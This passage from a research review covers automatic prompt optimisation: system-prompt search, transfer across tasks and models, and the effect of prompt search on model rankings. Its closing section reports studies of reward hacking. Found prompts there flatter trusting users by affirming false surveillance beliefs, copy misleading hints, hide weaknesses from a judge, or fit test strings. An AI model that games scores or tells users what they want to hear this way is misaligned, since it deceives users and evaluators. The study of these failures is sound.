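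Maths and reasoning tasks improved most and knowledge tasks least. An instruction to break a problem into parts can help with many sums. Zhang and colleagues suggest that knowledge questions mainly test whether a model can recall something from its training, such as the capital of a country, which a general instruction can't supply.

The test questions behind the 10% gain came from the same 42 benchmarks as the search, so the gain does not measure transfer to new tasks. A better test used five multilingual benchmarks that were not part of the search. The English system prompt, unchanged, produced statistically significant gains on all of them except Belebele, a reading test that includes many languages with little training data. ProTeGi ran a new search on each benchmark and produced no significant gain on any. The general prompt therefore worked better than prompts made for each task. However,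 one of the five benchmarks is a translation of MMLU, which was among the original 42, so it tests transfer to new languages more than to a new task.

### Searching for both layers at once

A system prompt has to work together with whatever task prompt follows it. SPRIG scores its candidates with one plain instruction per task, but a system prompt that makes up for a poor instruction may add nothing to a good one. Choi and colleagues therefore search for both layers. They look for the system prompt $s^{*}$ that gives the best average result over a range of tasks when each task has its own best prompt:

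$$s^{*} = \arg\max_{s} \; \mathbb{E}_{T_i} \, \mathbb{E}_{(q,a) \sim T_i} \big[ f(\mathrm{LLM}(s, u_i^{*}, q), a) \big]$$

$$u_i^{*} = \arg\max_{u} \; \mathbb{E}_{(q,a) \sim T_i} \big[ f(\mathrm{LLM}(s, u, q), a) \big]$$

Here $T_i$ is one of the tasks, $q$ is a query from it, $a$ is the correct answer and $f$ is the score function. The second line finds the best task prompt $u_i^{*}$ for a given system prompt. Changing the system prompt can change which task prompt is best, so neither line can be solved on its own. The method, MetaSPO, alternates between two loops:

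- The inner loop keeps the system prompt fixed. For each source task, the proposer reads three wrong answers, works out what the task prompt is missing and writes new versions. The program keeps the best three.
- The outer loop keeps the task prompts fixed. The proposer reads two wrong answers from every source task and writes nine new system prompts. The program tests them on all the tasks and keeps the best one.

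The program runs both loops three times. The inner loop helps but is not essential. On new tasks, with five subject areas weighted equally, the default system prompt averaged 30.3, the outer loop alone 38.2 and the full method 42.2.

Choi and colleagues tested MetaSPO with a three-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model on 14 unseen tasks from those five areas, which they call domains. Each task came with ten model-written task prompts that no search had improved. One version of MetaSPO searched for a single system prompt across all five domains, using four source tasks from each. Another searched for a separate system prompt for each domain. The default system prompt was "You are a helpful assistant." The rows below give the mean of the published scores within each domain.

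| Unseen tasks | Default | SPRIG, all domains | MetaSPO, all domains | MetaSPO, one domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions (4) | 33.3 | 37.0 | 39.1 | 43.0 |
| Product reviews (3) | 37.4 | 44.6 | 64.9 | 62.7 |
| Reasoning (3) | 42.8 | 43.0 | 49.5 | 52.2 |
| Safety (2) | 25.0 | 27.1 | 31.3 | 36.5 |
| Answers based on a given text (2) | 13.4 | 12.7 | 8.6 | 16.4 |
| Average of all 14 | 32.2 | 35.0 | 41.4 | 44.5 |

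The prompt for all domains gained 9.2 points on average, but almost two thirds of that gain came from the three review tasks. On the other 11 tasks, the gain averaged 4.2 points. Searching within a domain did better in every domain except reviews, as one would expect if a narrower prompt can include more specific advice.

### More source tasks and less work on new ones

The gain from MetaSPO was larger when the target task resembled the source tasks. Choi and colleagues measured the overlap in vocabulary between source and target tasks and found a correlation of 0.56 with the relative gain. Much of this correlation probably comes from the review tasks, which closely resemble their source tasks and also improved most. MetaSPO gave some benefit even when the tasks had little in common. A system prompt found on three other domains beat "Let's think step by step" on reasoning tasks, with an average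 similarity of only 0.12.

Increasing the number of source tasks from one to six also raised performance by 17.1% on reviews and 8.3% on reasoning, and made the results more stable. With only one source task, the search cannot distinguish general advice from advice that suits that task alone.

If the user has labelled examples of the new task, most of the improvement comes from searching for a task prompt. After such a search, the 14 tasks averaged 52.4 with the default system prompt and 55.2 with MetaSPO's, a gap of 2.8 points, compared with 12.3 without the search. The default system prompt with a task prompt found by search also did much better than MetaSPO's system prompt without one (52.4 against 44.5).

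A good system prompt can still reduce the work needed for the second search. On review and reasoning tasks, a task-prompt search that started with MetaSPO's system prompt matched the final result of one that started with the default system prompt, using 80% fewer iterations or 75% less data. These figures exclude the work of finding the system prompt, so the reduction matters most to someone with many tasks. The shop, with two or three jobs for its model, would probably do better to search for each task prompt directly.

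*SePO* instead trains an agent to write prompts on a mixture of tasks, and the agent then uses that skill to write a fresh prompt for each new task. On science questions and competition maths, this general training accounted for most of the gain. Unlike in MetaSPO's results, adding tasks to the mixture could hurt performance, because it was harder for the agent to develop one approach that suited them all.

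### What the average hides

On both tasks that required answers based on a given text, MetaSPO's prompt for all domains lowered the score by about a third, from 15.1 to 9.5 and from 11.6 to 7.7. The prompt found within that domain raised the original scores to 19.1 and 13.7, so the harm came from using a prompt that also had to serve other domains.

A search that maximises an average will accept a loss of five points elsewhere for a gain of 27 points on reviews. The loss doesn't appear in the figure of 41.4, or in the finding that 85% of the sampled task prompts worked better with MetaSPO's system prompts than with the default.

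Choi and colleagues don't identify what caused the harm. One clue is that a general system prompt written by hand for Anthropic's Claude also lowered both scores, to 11.4 and 9.9. Instructions to be thorough or analytical may lead a small model to write longer answers or add things that aren't in the text it was given. Testing this would require comparing the answers themselves.

The same conflict can occur within a single benchmark, as it did with Gao and colleagues' maths problems, but it is more likely across several domains.

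### Choosing a prompt by its worst domain

One remedy is to judge a prompt by the domain on which it does worst. In symbols, the search looks for

$$p^{*} = \arg\max_{p} \; \min_{d} \; \frac{1}{n_d} \sum_{i \in d} f\big(M(p, x_i), y_i\big)$$

where $d$ is a domain with $n_d$ examples. A large gain on reviews can't compensate for a loss elsewhere under this rule, because only the lowest domain average counts.

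*InsightChain* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used this rule in a system that explores a table of data, forms a hypothesis, tests it and draws a chart. The tables had no reference analyses, so judge models scored the results from 1 to 10. The search, VG-COPRO, used tables from finance, healthcare, social science, climate and sports. The paper calls its rule "leave-one-domain-out", but all five domains guided the search. The actual test of transfer used 135 tables from five other domains, such as education and energy.

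The original prompts averaged 7.38 on those new domains. Prompts from four other search methods, including OPRO and MIPROv2, averaged between 7.00 and 7.27. OPRO had gained 0.30 points on new tables from the domains used in the search, but it lost 0.11 on the new domains. VG-COPRO gained 1.16 points on the new domains in the main run, and 0.44 and 0.91 in two further runs.

These gains can't be credited to the worst-domain rule alone, because VG-COPRO also gives the proposer a separate score for each aspect of the analysis and has a judge model look at the finished chart. When each change was added separately to a simpler search, the worst-domain rule gained 1.36 points on the new domains, the detailed scores 1.26 and the chart judge 1.23. All three together gained 1.24. These differences are much smaller than the variation between runs. Some of the gain may also reflect the main judge's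 preferences, because that judge, Gemini 3 Flash, was also the target model, and the paper's check with judges from other companies did not include VG-COPRO.

The worst-domain rule also has a weakness when some domains are harder than others. In MetaSPO's results, answers based on a given text had by far the lowest scores under every prompt, so the rule would have compared prompts on that domain alone. It would have ranked "You are a helpful assistant", which scored 13.4 there, above the prompt that scored 8.6 there but gained 27 points on reviews. Comparing gains over the seed prompt instead of raw scores would stop the hardest domain from always determining the choice, but the rule would still reject that prompt. Using a separate prompt for each domain is more practical in this case, since those prompts improved all 14 tasks.

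Noise is also a problem, because Sun, Zhang and colleagues chose prompts using 20 validation tables, or about four per domain. An average over four tables is unreliable, and one of the five domains may have the lowest average only because its tables happened to be harder.

### What predicts transfer

Shared skills and similar wording both seem to make transfer more likely, but they describe the tasks and not the prompts. Gong and Wen (2026), in *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, looked at which additions to a prompt go with better or worse results on each type of task. They collected 2,095 steps from MIPROv2 searches on 11 benchmarks. For each kind of edit, they compared the change in accuracy at steps that included it with the change at steps that didn't, after adjusting for the state of the prompt beforehand. Four associations held up after a correction for testing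 many combinations:

| Edit | Type of task | Difference in accuracy change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Adding reminders such as "make sure to" or "do not" | Maths | -10.3 |
| Asking the model to be brief or simple | Logic | -8.3 |
| Adding redundant or irrelevant text | Step-by-step operations on letters or lists | -6.0 |
| Asking the model to monitor its own reasoning | Step-by-step operations on letters or lists | +6.2 |

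If these associations are causal, a sentence that helps on one benchmark can easily do harm on another, and a prompt full of reminders would be a poor choice for maths. But they may not be causal, because a search tends to add reminders after failures, so the prompts with reminders may already have been performing badly. The maths result also comes mainly from one set of word problems, MultiArith, since the unadjusted difference on GSM8K was only about two points. Accuracy on the two sets started at about 97%, so edits had far more room to lower it than to raise it.

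That high starting point may explain an apparent conflict with SPRIG. In a weaker, exploratory result, Gong and Wen found that instructions to reason step by step were associated with lower accuracy on maths, whereas SPRIG's prompts were full of such instructions and greatly improved performance on maths. SPRIG's target models were small and dated from 2024, while Gong and Wen's included GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-R1, which work through school maths problems with little or no prompting. Advice about method can help on another task only if the model isn't already following it there.

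The system prompt that Gao and colleagues trained on only two competition maths problems also improved results on other reasoning benchmarks. This fits the idea that shared skills matter more than the number of source tasks, although the researchers chose the two problems carefully.

### Shared answer formats

Two tasks can share an answer format as well as a skill, and most transfer experiments don't show which one carried over. In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, GEPA's prompt for maths problems corrected 18 answers. In 12 of those cases, the model had originally used up its 4,096-token limit without putting an answer in the required box. A prompt that fixes this would raise scores on any other benchmark with boxed answers and a similar limit, and in a transfer table the increase would look like a gain in mathematical ability.

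Something similar may explain MetaSPO's large gains on reviews. The hand-written Claude prompt, which isn't about reviews, raised the average on those three tasks from 37.4 to 54.8. A small model with the default prompt may often fail on them for a reason unrelated to understanding the review, such as giving its rating in the wrong format. The published scores don't show whether this is the case.

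Format can also make a good prompt look harmful. *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?* (2026) examined HotpotQA prompts that required the model to output only a JSON object (a structured format that programs can read). With the initial prompt, 2.7% of outputs had reasoning before the object. After optimisation, the share rose to 25.7% with TextGrad, 38.9% with GEPA and 62.2% with MIPROv2. The new prompts scored higher, perhaps because the reasoning helped, but a strict program would reject all the outputs that had reasoning before the object. A more tolerant program would accept them if the model had enough tokens to finish. The same prompt could therefore show positive or negative transfer, depending on how strict the target task's format rules are.

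To help separate these effects, the transfer table could include an extra row with the score of a prompt that states only the target task's answer format. If the shop's refund prompt improved the sorting of messages by department, but no more than "Reply with the name of one department" did, the shop would know that its search had found nothing about customers' messages that applied to both jobs.

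## Whether a prompt found for one model works on another

A search fits a prompt to its target model as well as to the task. If the kitchenware shop switches to a newer model, prompt C will still describe refund requests correctly, but the new model may respond to it differently. Companies replace their models often, and repeating every search each time would be expensive.

Transfer could also make the original search cheaper. Running the target model is usually most of a search's cost, so the shop could search on a small, cheap model and use the winning prompt on a larger one. To find out whether this works, it would need to score the larger model with the seed prompt, the borrowed prompt, and a prompt found by searching on the larger model itself.

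### Chess puzzles on eight models

*Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, from October 2026, tried many such pairings. Its target models were given a chess position as text and a list of the legal moves, and had to name the best move. The paper used 1,118 puzzles from the website Lichess, 559 for searching and 559 for testing. Each solution is one to five moves long, and a model has to find every move to solve the puzzle.

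Six search methods, including GEPA and MIPROv2, started from the seed prompt "Solve the chess puzzle by finding the single best move." and searched for a better one for each model. Gemini 3.5 Flash proposed prompts for every method that needed a proposer. The table shows the percentage of test puzzles solved, averaged over three runs.

| Target model | Seed prompt | Best search method |
|---|---|---|
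| GPT-4o Mini | 5.8 | 5.9 |
| Jev 1.13 | 7.3 | 9.3 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 8.5 | 10.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.6 | 12.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.5 | 16.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 26.3 | 33.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 31.7 | no improvement |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 31.9 | 32.7 |

Only Jev, Qwen, DeepSeek and Flash Lite made statistically significant gains. Each model's best prompt was then run unchanged on the other seven models. Luna's was excluded because it was the seed, which left seven prompts and 49 pairings. Accuracy rose in 31 pairings, fell in 16 and stayed the same in two.

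The 49 results come from only seven prompts, so they aren't independent evidence of a general benefit. Jev's prompt accounts for seven of the rises. The other six prompts produced 24 rises and 16 falls, which is weak evidence that borrowing a prompt usually helps.

The prompt found for Jev raised accuracy on every other model, by 0.18 to 3.10 points. The largest gain was on DeepSeek V4 Pro, which went from 14.49% to 17.59%, solving about 17 more puzzles. Searches on DeepSeek itself had averaged 16.28% at best. The prompt found for Flash Lite had produced by far the largest gain on its own model, but it lowered accuracy on five of the other seven.

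Jev solves half as many puzzles as DeepSeek, but it didn't write the better prompt, because it can only pick a move from the list. Any new instructions in the prompt came from Gemini 3.5 Flash, which solves 55% of the puzzles, and Jev's answers only helped to select among them. The prompt may have transferred so well because Jev can't give an illegal or badly formatted answer. A prompt can therefore raise Jev's score only by leading it to better moves. With the seed prompt, 4.9% of Flash Lite's answers were not legal moves, so a search on that model could also raise the score by fixing errors that other models rarely make.

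Models also respond differently to worked examples. One of the six methods only added examples to the seed instruction, which raised Flash Lite's score from 26.3% to 32.4% but lowered Luna's from 31.7% to 23.2%. With the seed prompt, Luna's replies averaged about 1,500 tokens and Flash Lite's averaged 14, so examples that show a move without reasoning may have led Luna to reason less about the position. The best method for Flash Lite produced prompts that were 78% examples, which would explain why its prompt hurt performance on other models.

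The exact figures are less reliable than they look. The paper chose each model's prompt by its best single score on the 559 test puzzles, then measured transfer on the same puzzles. This favours prompts that happen to suit those puzzles, perhaps on other models too. Jev's prompt beat DeepSeek's own by only about seven puzzles, and that gap is between one selected prompt and an average over three searches.

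### From puzzles to play

The same paper tested whether the puzzle prompts improved play against Stockfish, a very strong chess program. This test changes the task instead of the model. Three models each played three games from each of ten positions, making up to ten moves per game. Stockfish estimated how much worse each move was than the best available one, in hundredths of a pawn. The table gives results with the seed prompt and then with the best puzzle prompt.

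| | Flash Lite | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Qwen3.8 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss per move | 56 → 53 | 4,608 → 4,517 | 7,094 → 7,030 |
| Median loss per move | 8 → 8 | 47 → 33 | 71 → 48 |
| Games lost by checkmate, out of 30 | 0 → 0 | 9 → 6 | 14 → 9 |

None of the changes in average loss was statistically significant. The averages for DeepSeek and Qwen are very large because missing or allowing a checkmate carries a huge penalty, so a few moves determine them. The medians are more encouraging, and the two models together lost 15 games by checkmate instead of 23, but with 60 games that difference could be due to chance.

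A modest effect would not be surprising, because a puzzle always has a decisive move to find, while many positions in a game are balanced and call for a different kind of judgement.

### From smaller models to larger ones

Agrawal and colleagues took the prompts that GEPA had found with Qwen3 8B and tried them on GPT-4.1 Mini. Qwen had been both proposer and target, so a small model wrote these prompts. The table shows gains, in points, over the seed prompt.

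| Benchmark | Qwen's prompts on Qwen | Qwen's prompts on GPT-4.1 Mini | GPT-4.1 Mini's own prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 20.0 | 27.7 | 31.0 |
| HoVer | 17.0 | 8.3 | 5.3 |
| PUPA | 11.0 | 11.5 | 15.9 |
| AIME-2025 | 4.7 | 3.3 | 10.0 |
| LiveBench-Math | 3.3 | 1.1 | 5.9 |
| IFBench | 1.7 | 2.0 | 4.9 |
| Average | 9.62 | 9.00 | 12.19 |

On average, the prompts GEPA found for Qwen helped GPT-4.1 Mini almost as much as they had helped Qwen. They also did better than the prompts TextGrad and MIPROv2 found by searching on GPT-4.1 Mini directly, which gained only about six points. A new GEPA search on GPT-4.1 Mini would have added about three more points.

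The average combines very different results. The borrowed prompts achieved 91% of the gain from GPT-4.1 Mini's own prompts on HotpotQA, HoVer and PUPA, but only 31% on IFBench and the two sets of maths problems. HotpotQA alone accounted for half of the total gain. Each result comes from a single search, so the borrowed prompt's lead on HoVer may be luck.

Choi and colleagues ran a similar test with MetaSPO. They gave three other models the system prompts found on their small Llama 3.2 model. The scores are averages over the review and reasoning tasks only.

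| Model | Default prompt | "Let's think step by step" | Borrowed prompts | Model's own prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9 | 59.6 | 70.1 | 69.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 58.2 | 65.5 | 68.3 | 73.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 77.2 | 75.9 | 78.3 | 79.6 |

The prompts found on the original model beat the default on all three new models. On Llama 3.1 8B, a close relative of the original model, they did as well as prompts from a new search. On Qwen, they kept two thirds of the gain but scored only 2.8 points higher than the plain step-by-step prompt. On GPT-4o mini, they added just 1.1 points, though a new search on that model added only 2.4. The choice of domains probably makes transfer look better than it would elsewhere, because MetaSPO had gained most on reviews with the original model.

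The results for SPRIG are much weaker. Zhang and colleagues exchanged prompts among their three similarly sized open models. SPRIG's system prompts and ProTeGi's task prompts both still helped somewhat, but less than on the models they were found for. They then tried the prompts on bigger models from the same three families, such as the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Neither kind of prompt produced a statistically significant gain alone, and the two together improved the average score by 1.6%.

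In their abstract, Zhang and colleagues write that the system prompts "generalize effectively across model families, parameter sizes, and languages". Their results support the claim about languages but give little support to the claims about model families and parameter sizes.

### What carries over

These differences may arise because information about a task helps any model that lacks it, while a correction for one model's habits helps only models with the same habits. GEPA's prompt for HotpotQA described what the second search should look for, which was information GPT-4.1 Mini had no other source for. SPRIG's prompts were mostly general advice about reasoning, which a bigger model may already follow.

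*APO-DD* (Takada, Okatsu and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing the two kinds of content separately. The target model had to untangle overlapping conversations in a group chat by deciding whether each message started a new conversation or continued an earlier one. The researchers adapted GEPA to change the task instructions, the layout of the chat, or both. For example, a new layout might list the people in each conversation, and new instructions might warn the model not to rely only on shared keywords.

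The search used Qwen3.5-9B and four versions of the task, which differed in what the model had to select and whether it could read later messages. On Qwen, a new layout improved the average score in all four versions. The best one reached 68.7, compared with 57.5 for the best hand-written prompt. New instructions helped less consistently.

The pattern was reversed on Gemma-4-12B, a Google model. Most of the new layouts scored below the seed prompt, while the new instructions beat it in three of the four versions. In the fourth, the search had kept the seed. Overfitting to particular chats probably didn't cause this, because Qwen's best layout also scored highest on chats about other topics and on chats from Slack, a different platform. That layout seems to have suited how Qwen processes a chat.

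This result fits the explanation, but it comes from one search per setting and one new model. Layout and instructions also weren't fully separated, since the best layout included a short instruction to consider the meaning of messages as well as who wrote them.

Some prompts that correct a model's habits also work on other models, because models can share the same fault. MetaSPO's gains on reviews may have come from correcting the answer format, and if so, that correction also worked on other small models. The amount of detail in a prompt may also affect transfer, since TextReg, which removes narrow rules, had a larger lead on a new model than on the original one. In *No Loss, No Gain*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025) rewrite the prompt in a shorter, more general form after five failed edits in a row. They report that their prompts, found on DeepSeek-V3, transferred to other models better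 than those from competing methods.

How much a prompt helps the model it was found for does not reliably predict whether it will help another. Flash Lite's chess prompt and the chat layouts were the most successful on the models they were found for, but they worsened results on others.

### Comparing models under one prompt

Benchmarks usually give every model the same prompt, which may suit some models better than others. Flash Lite solved fewer chess puzzles than Luna or Muse Spark with the seed prompt, but more than either when each model used the prompt from its best search.

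Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization before Evaluation*, measured how much model rankings change when the prompt is optimized for each model. They ranked five models from 2024, whose names they withheld, under a shared prompt, then used TextGrad to improve the prompt for each model separately and ranked them again. They tested the models on three public datasets and five from business software.

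They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings are identical, 0 if unrelated and -1 if one is the reverse of the other. It averaged 0.23 over the eight datasets, so only about six of the ten pairs of models kept their order. With MIPRO, which also adds worked examples, tau averaged 0.36 on the three public datasets.

Some of the changes were too large to be noise. On a task of extracting data from delivery notes, Model B scored 24.6% with the shared prompt because it often returned empty results. A new prompt raised this to 73.1%. On GSM8K, Model D, which has only eight billion parameters, rose from 81.3% to 93.0% and overtook Model B for first place. Part of that gain came from how answers were scored. In one problem, Model D correctly worked out that 91 trees were left but ended its reply with "after 10 years". The scoring program took the last number as the answer,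 so it read 10 and marked the reply wrong. The new prompt included an instruction to put the final answer at the end.

The low average tau exaggerates the effect of prompt search, because some of the original rankings were unreliable. On GSM8K, all five models scored between 80.7% and 85.0% on 300 questions before the search, with a standard error of about two points each, so a different sample of questions could have changed their order even with the same prompts. On a small database task, the test set also included the examples used in the search.

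Searching separately for each model adds a different kind of luck, because some searches find poor prompts. On questions about a company's products, Model C scored highest under the shared prompt, at 68.2%, and lowest after the search, at 64.9%. Sadjoli and colleagues ran each search only once, so the drop may reflect one bad prompt rather than a worse model. Keeping the shared prompt as an option and repeating the searches would make such results easier to interpret.

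The shop would face the same problem when choosing a new model. Testing its current model and a replacement with prompt C would favour the current model, because the search fitted C to that model. A fairer test would run the same search on both models, with the same number of rollouts, and then test each model with its own winning prompt on messages that neither search had used.

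## Searching for a behaviour instead of a correct answer

Suppose the kitchenware shop now wants its model to write honest, friendly replies to customers. There is no list of correct answers, so a search needs a score that stands in for honesty or friendliness, usually a rating from a judge model. The search will favour prompts that raise the score, even when they miss the aim. Automatic Prompt Engineer (APE) did this even on a simple rhyming task. The score and the aim usually differ more for a behaviour, since a reply can earn a high rating for friendliness by agreeing with whatever the customer believes.

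Reward hacking occurs when a model raises its score in ways that bypass or damage the aim. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) traces the problem to Goodhart's law, the principle that an imperfect measure of a goal becomes unreliable once someone optimises hard for it. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) found that using reinforcement learning to reward models only for persuasive success substantially increased misaligned behaviour, including fabrication. The reward favoured whatever shifted the listener's beliefs most, whether or not it was honest, and a prompt search using the same score would do the same.

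### APE's search for truthful answers

In 2022, Zhou and colleagues used APE to look for prompts that would make InstructGPT more truthful. They used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions on subjects such as health, law and politics that can lead models to repeat common falsehoods. One judge model rated whether each answer was true, and another rated whether it was informative. In earlier tests, both models' ratings had matched human ratings more than 90% of the time.

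The proposer wrote 200 candidates, and the program scored them on 100 of the questions. Zhou and colleagues then picked the ten best prompts for truth, the ten best for informativeness and the ten best for answers that were both, and tested them on the other 717 questions. More than 40% of answers were both true and informative with APE's prompts, compared with 30% with a human-written prompt. Zhou and colleagues weren't surprised by that lead, because nobody had chosen the human prompt with much care.

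Some of the prompts that scored best on truth alone did so by making the model answer "No comment", which counts as true because it asserts nothing false. The instructions APE found tended to favour either truth or informativeness at the expense of the other.

Three invented prompts for the shop, with invented figures, show how the score determines which one wins. The model answers 100 questions about products with each prompt.

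| Prompt | True | Informative | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| F: "Answer every question as fully as you can." | 40 | 95 | 38 |
| G: "Answer only if the catalogue settles the question. Otherwise say you have no comment." | 90 | 30 | 25 |
| H: "Answer from the catalogue and mention anything it leaves open." | 60 | 80 | 50 |

F scores highest on informativeness, G on truth and H on the combination. But in the last column, "no comment" and a false claim that a pan is safe in the oven both count as zero, although the false claim is much worse for the shop. If each false answer cancels out one good answer, F scores 38 - 60 = -22, G scores 25 - 10 = 15 and H scores 50 - 40 = 10, so G wins. The shop has to decide how bad each kind of mistake is and build that into the score before the search, because the search can't determine it.

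Including examples where the desired behaviour would be wrong also helps close the gap. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) used GEPA to search for prompts that help models deal with false assumptions in questions, such as asking why a pan is dishwasher-safe when it isn't. A judge model scored the answers from 0 to 5. The validation set had 50 questions with false assumptions and 50 with true ones, so a prompt that made the model object to everything would lose points on half the questions. However, Gemini 3 Flash was both judge and proposer, so the search had no independent check on that model's preferences.

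### Three tasks with flawed rewards

In *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible* (2026), Biddulph and Carroll tried to produce reward hacking and see whether the winning prompt would describe it. They ran GEPA on three tasks with deliberately flawed rewards, and also trained models on the same rewards by reinforcement learning.

- Hinted MMLU uses multiple-choice exam questions, half of which include a hint that points to a wrong answer. The reward favours following the hint where there is one and answering correctly elsewhere.
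- Targeted Sycophancy uses simulated users who ask about false or speculative ideas. Notes from earlier conversations show that some users follow AI advice without question, while others check it. The reward favours agreeing with the trusting users.
- Word Chain asks the model to link words through common phrases, such as ROCK, ROLL and DICE ("rock and roll", "roll the dice"), and then to criticise its own chain. A judge model reads the criticism, so admitting a weak link can lower the score.

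One winning prompt for Targeted Sycophancy explicitly told the model to check the user's history and classify them as "The Skeptic" or "The Believer". If a sceptic suspected that their tiles were tracking them, the model should say that there was no scientific evidence for this and refer to stress and the brain's tendency to find patterns. If a believer had a similar suspicion, the model should say that it was real and refer to covert surveillance and quantum technology. The prompt also had many style rules, such as using bold type heavily and avoiding headings.

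Biddulph and Carroll checked how often the prompts described the hacking, and how often models trained by reinforcement learning mentioned it in their written reasoning. A large majority of the prompts that caused frequent hacking described it. In all three tasks, trained models that hacked at similar rates mentioned it less consistently. In Targeted Sycophancy, the trained models very rarely mentioned in their reasoning that they treated trusting users differently.

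This comparison favours prompts because Biddulph and Carroll chose tasks where a model can hack without reasoning about it first. In programming, cheating a test usually takes some planning, so the reasoning tends to reveal it. A prompt still has a practical advantage because a person can read it once before anyone uses the model, whereas reasoning only appears as the model handles each case.

### Deleting the unwanted instructions

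A readable prompt is also easy to edit. Biddulph and Carroll had a language model edit the winning prompts to remove only the instructions that described hacking. The flawed reward generally went down, the hacking rate fell, and the true reward, which measured what they wanted, went up. The winning prompts had therefore also contained some useful advice.

The example of an edited prompt shows that the true reward can have gaps too. After editing, the prompt for Targeted Sycophancy still told the model to say that there was no scientific evidence, to cite causes such as stress and fatigue, and to give professional-sounding advice such as seeking therapy. That works when every user has a false or speculative idea. However, a user with an odd but accurate complaint would get the same reply, and the task would not penalise it.

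Biddulph and Carroll also developed a way to shorten prompts automatically by removing the parts that don't contribute to the reward. In the sycophancy example, this removed most of the style rules but kept the instructions for sorting users and answering each type. Shortening matters because prompts found by search can become too long to check carefully. In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026), GEPA expanded a prompt for computer tasks from 5 lines to 195. The additions included the names of individual test tasks and pieces of text that the scoring program looked for in the output. Those lines show that the prompt was fitting the test, but a reader would have to find them among the 195.

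In two of the three tasks, no prompt matched the reward that reinforcement learning reached. GEPA makes a few large changes to a prompt, while reinforcement learning makes many small changes to the weights, and some strategies may be hard to put into words. To narrow the gap, Biddulph and Carroll gave GEPA example answers from a teacher, a model already trained by reinforcement learning on the same task. This improved GEPA's results even when the examples left out the teacher's reasoning. The teacher could therefore be a model that doesn't reason in words, and the resulting prompt would be a readable account of some of what that model had learned.

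The method could also find flaws in a reward before anyone trains a model on it. If a top-scoring prompt tells the model to copy the hints, developers know to remove them from the questions.

### Whether the strategy has to appear in the text

The argument for this approach is that the target model's weights stay the same during a prompt search, so any lasting change in its behaviour must come from the new text. Biddulph and Carroll conclude that a strategy GEPA learns must be stated in the prompt, most likely in plain English. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) gives an independent example. Its GEPA prompts spelled out signals that agents could use to make better decisions, although neither the agents nor GEPA had received the label that marked unsafe cases.

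But a text can cause a behaviour without describing it. Some of Biddulph and Carroll's edited prompts no longer contained the main description of the hacking, but other phrases still encouraged it. For example, a prompt that told the model to use jargon such as "quantum" and "surveillance" tended to make it support users' false beliefs. In Hinted MMLU, some hints looked like a script for grading answers, and describing the model as a "logic engine" that works with such scripts made it copy the hinted answer more often. Worked examples of hacking can also encourage it. The edited prompts still caused less hacking than the originals, and Biddulph and Carroll think a careful human reader could spot such phrases. That seems plausible for a single short prompt, though the language model they used as an editor missed them.

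A prompt also may not mention a hack that the model already uses. In an early version of Word Chain, the model often wrote no criticism of its own chain before the search, so GEPA didn't need to add an instruction to leave it out. Biddulph and Carroll had to change the task so that the model criticised itself properly at the start. A clean prompt therefore shows at most that the search added no visible exploit.

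*Prompts have evil twins* (2023) found that unintelligible text can often replace an ordinary prompt and produce similar behaviour. Gradient-based searches can find such text because they change individual tokens without regard to meaning. Biddulph and Carroll say that GEPA's proposer is a language model that writes ordinary prose, and that they never saw it produce a completely unreadable prompt. They would expect one only if someone trained the proposer to write that way.

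A search may never find the strategy, which is the hardest problem for the argument. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) tested this with a hidden trait in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*. They told a model that it loved a certain animal, such as cats, and had it continue thousands of number sequences. The sequences looked unrelated to animals, but training another model on data like this can pass on the preference. Hu and colleagues then searched for a system prompt $s$ that would make the original model as likely as possible to produce the same numbers.

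In theory, the data identify the hidden prompt $s^{*}$. The average error in predicting the numbers is

$$L(s) = C + \mathbb{E}_x\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\Pr(\cdot \mid x, s^{*}) \,\|\, \Pr(\cdot \mid x, s)\big)$$

where $x$ is a request to continue a sequence and $C$ doesn't depend on $s$. The last term measures how far the model's predictions under $s$ are from its predictions under $s^{*}$. It is zero when they match and positive otherwise. Under mild conditions, no two prompts give identical predictions for every input, so $s^{*}$ is the only prompt with the lowest error.

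In practice, the result depended on the search method. The table shows results over 20 runs with a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model.

| Prompt | Error on new sequences | Runs that named the animal |
|---|---|---|
| The hidden prompt | 0.410 | |
| No prompt | 0.523 | |
| Found by OPRO | 0.551 | 0 |
| Found by GBDA, a gradient-based method | 0.452 | 0 |
| Found by SALVE | 0.437 | 18 |

OPRO, which used GPT-5.4 mini as the proposer, did worse than no prompt. One of its prompts told the model to be "a strict numeric puzzle solver", a sensible guess from the examples that misses the trait. GBDA found prompts that fitted the numbers fairly well, but they were gibberish. SALVE, Hu and colleagues' own method, uses gradients to adjust a soft prompt, asks the same model to write that prompt out in words, and keeps the sentences that best predict the data. It needs access to the model's internals,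 so it isn't a black-box search.

These results show that a black-box search can miss a pattern that training picks up, if the examples give a reader no clue to it. A harmless-looking prompt therefore doesn't prove that a reward or a dataset is harmless. GEPA might still find the hacks in Biddulph and Carroll's tasks, where a proposer could see from the conversations that the reward favoured flattery.

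Readers of Biddulph and Carroll's study discussed how to find what a prompt leaves out. One suggestion was to repeat the search with different random seeds and see whether the prompts agree. Another was to describe the missing part with tools that interpret a model's internal activations. Someone replied that this might be interesting but was unsure how it would work. A later, more concrete proposal was to compare the activations of the prompted model with those of the model trained by reinforcement learning and apply the tools to the difference.

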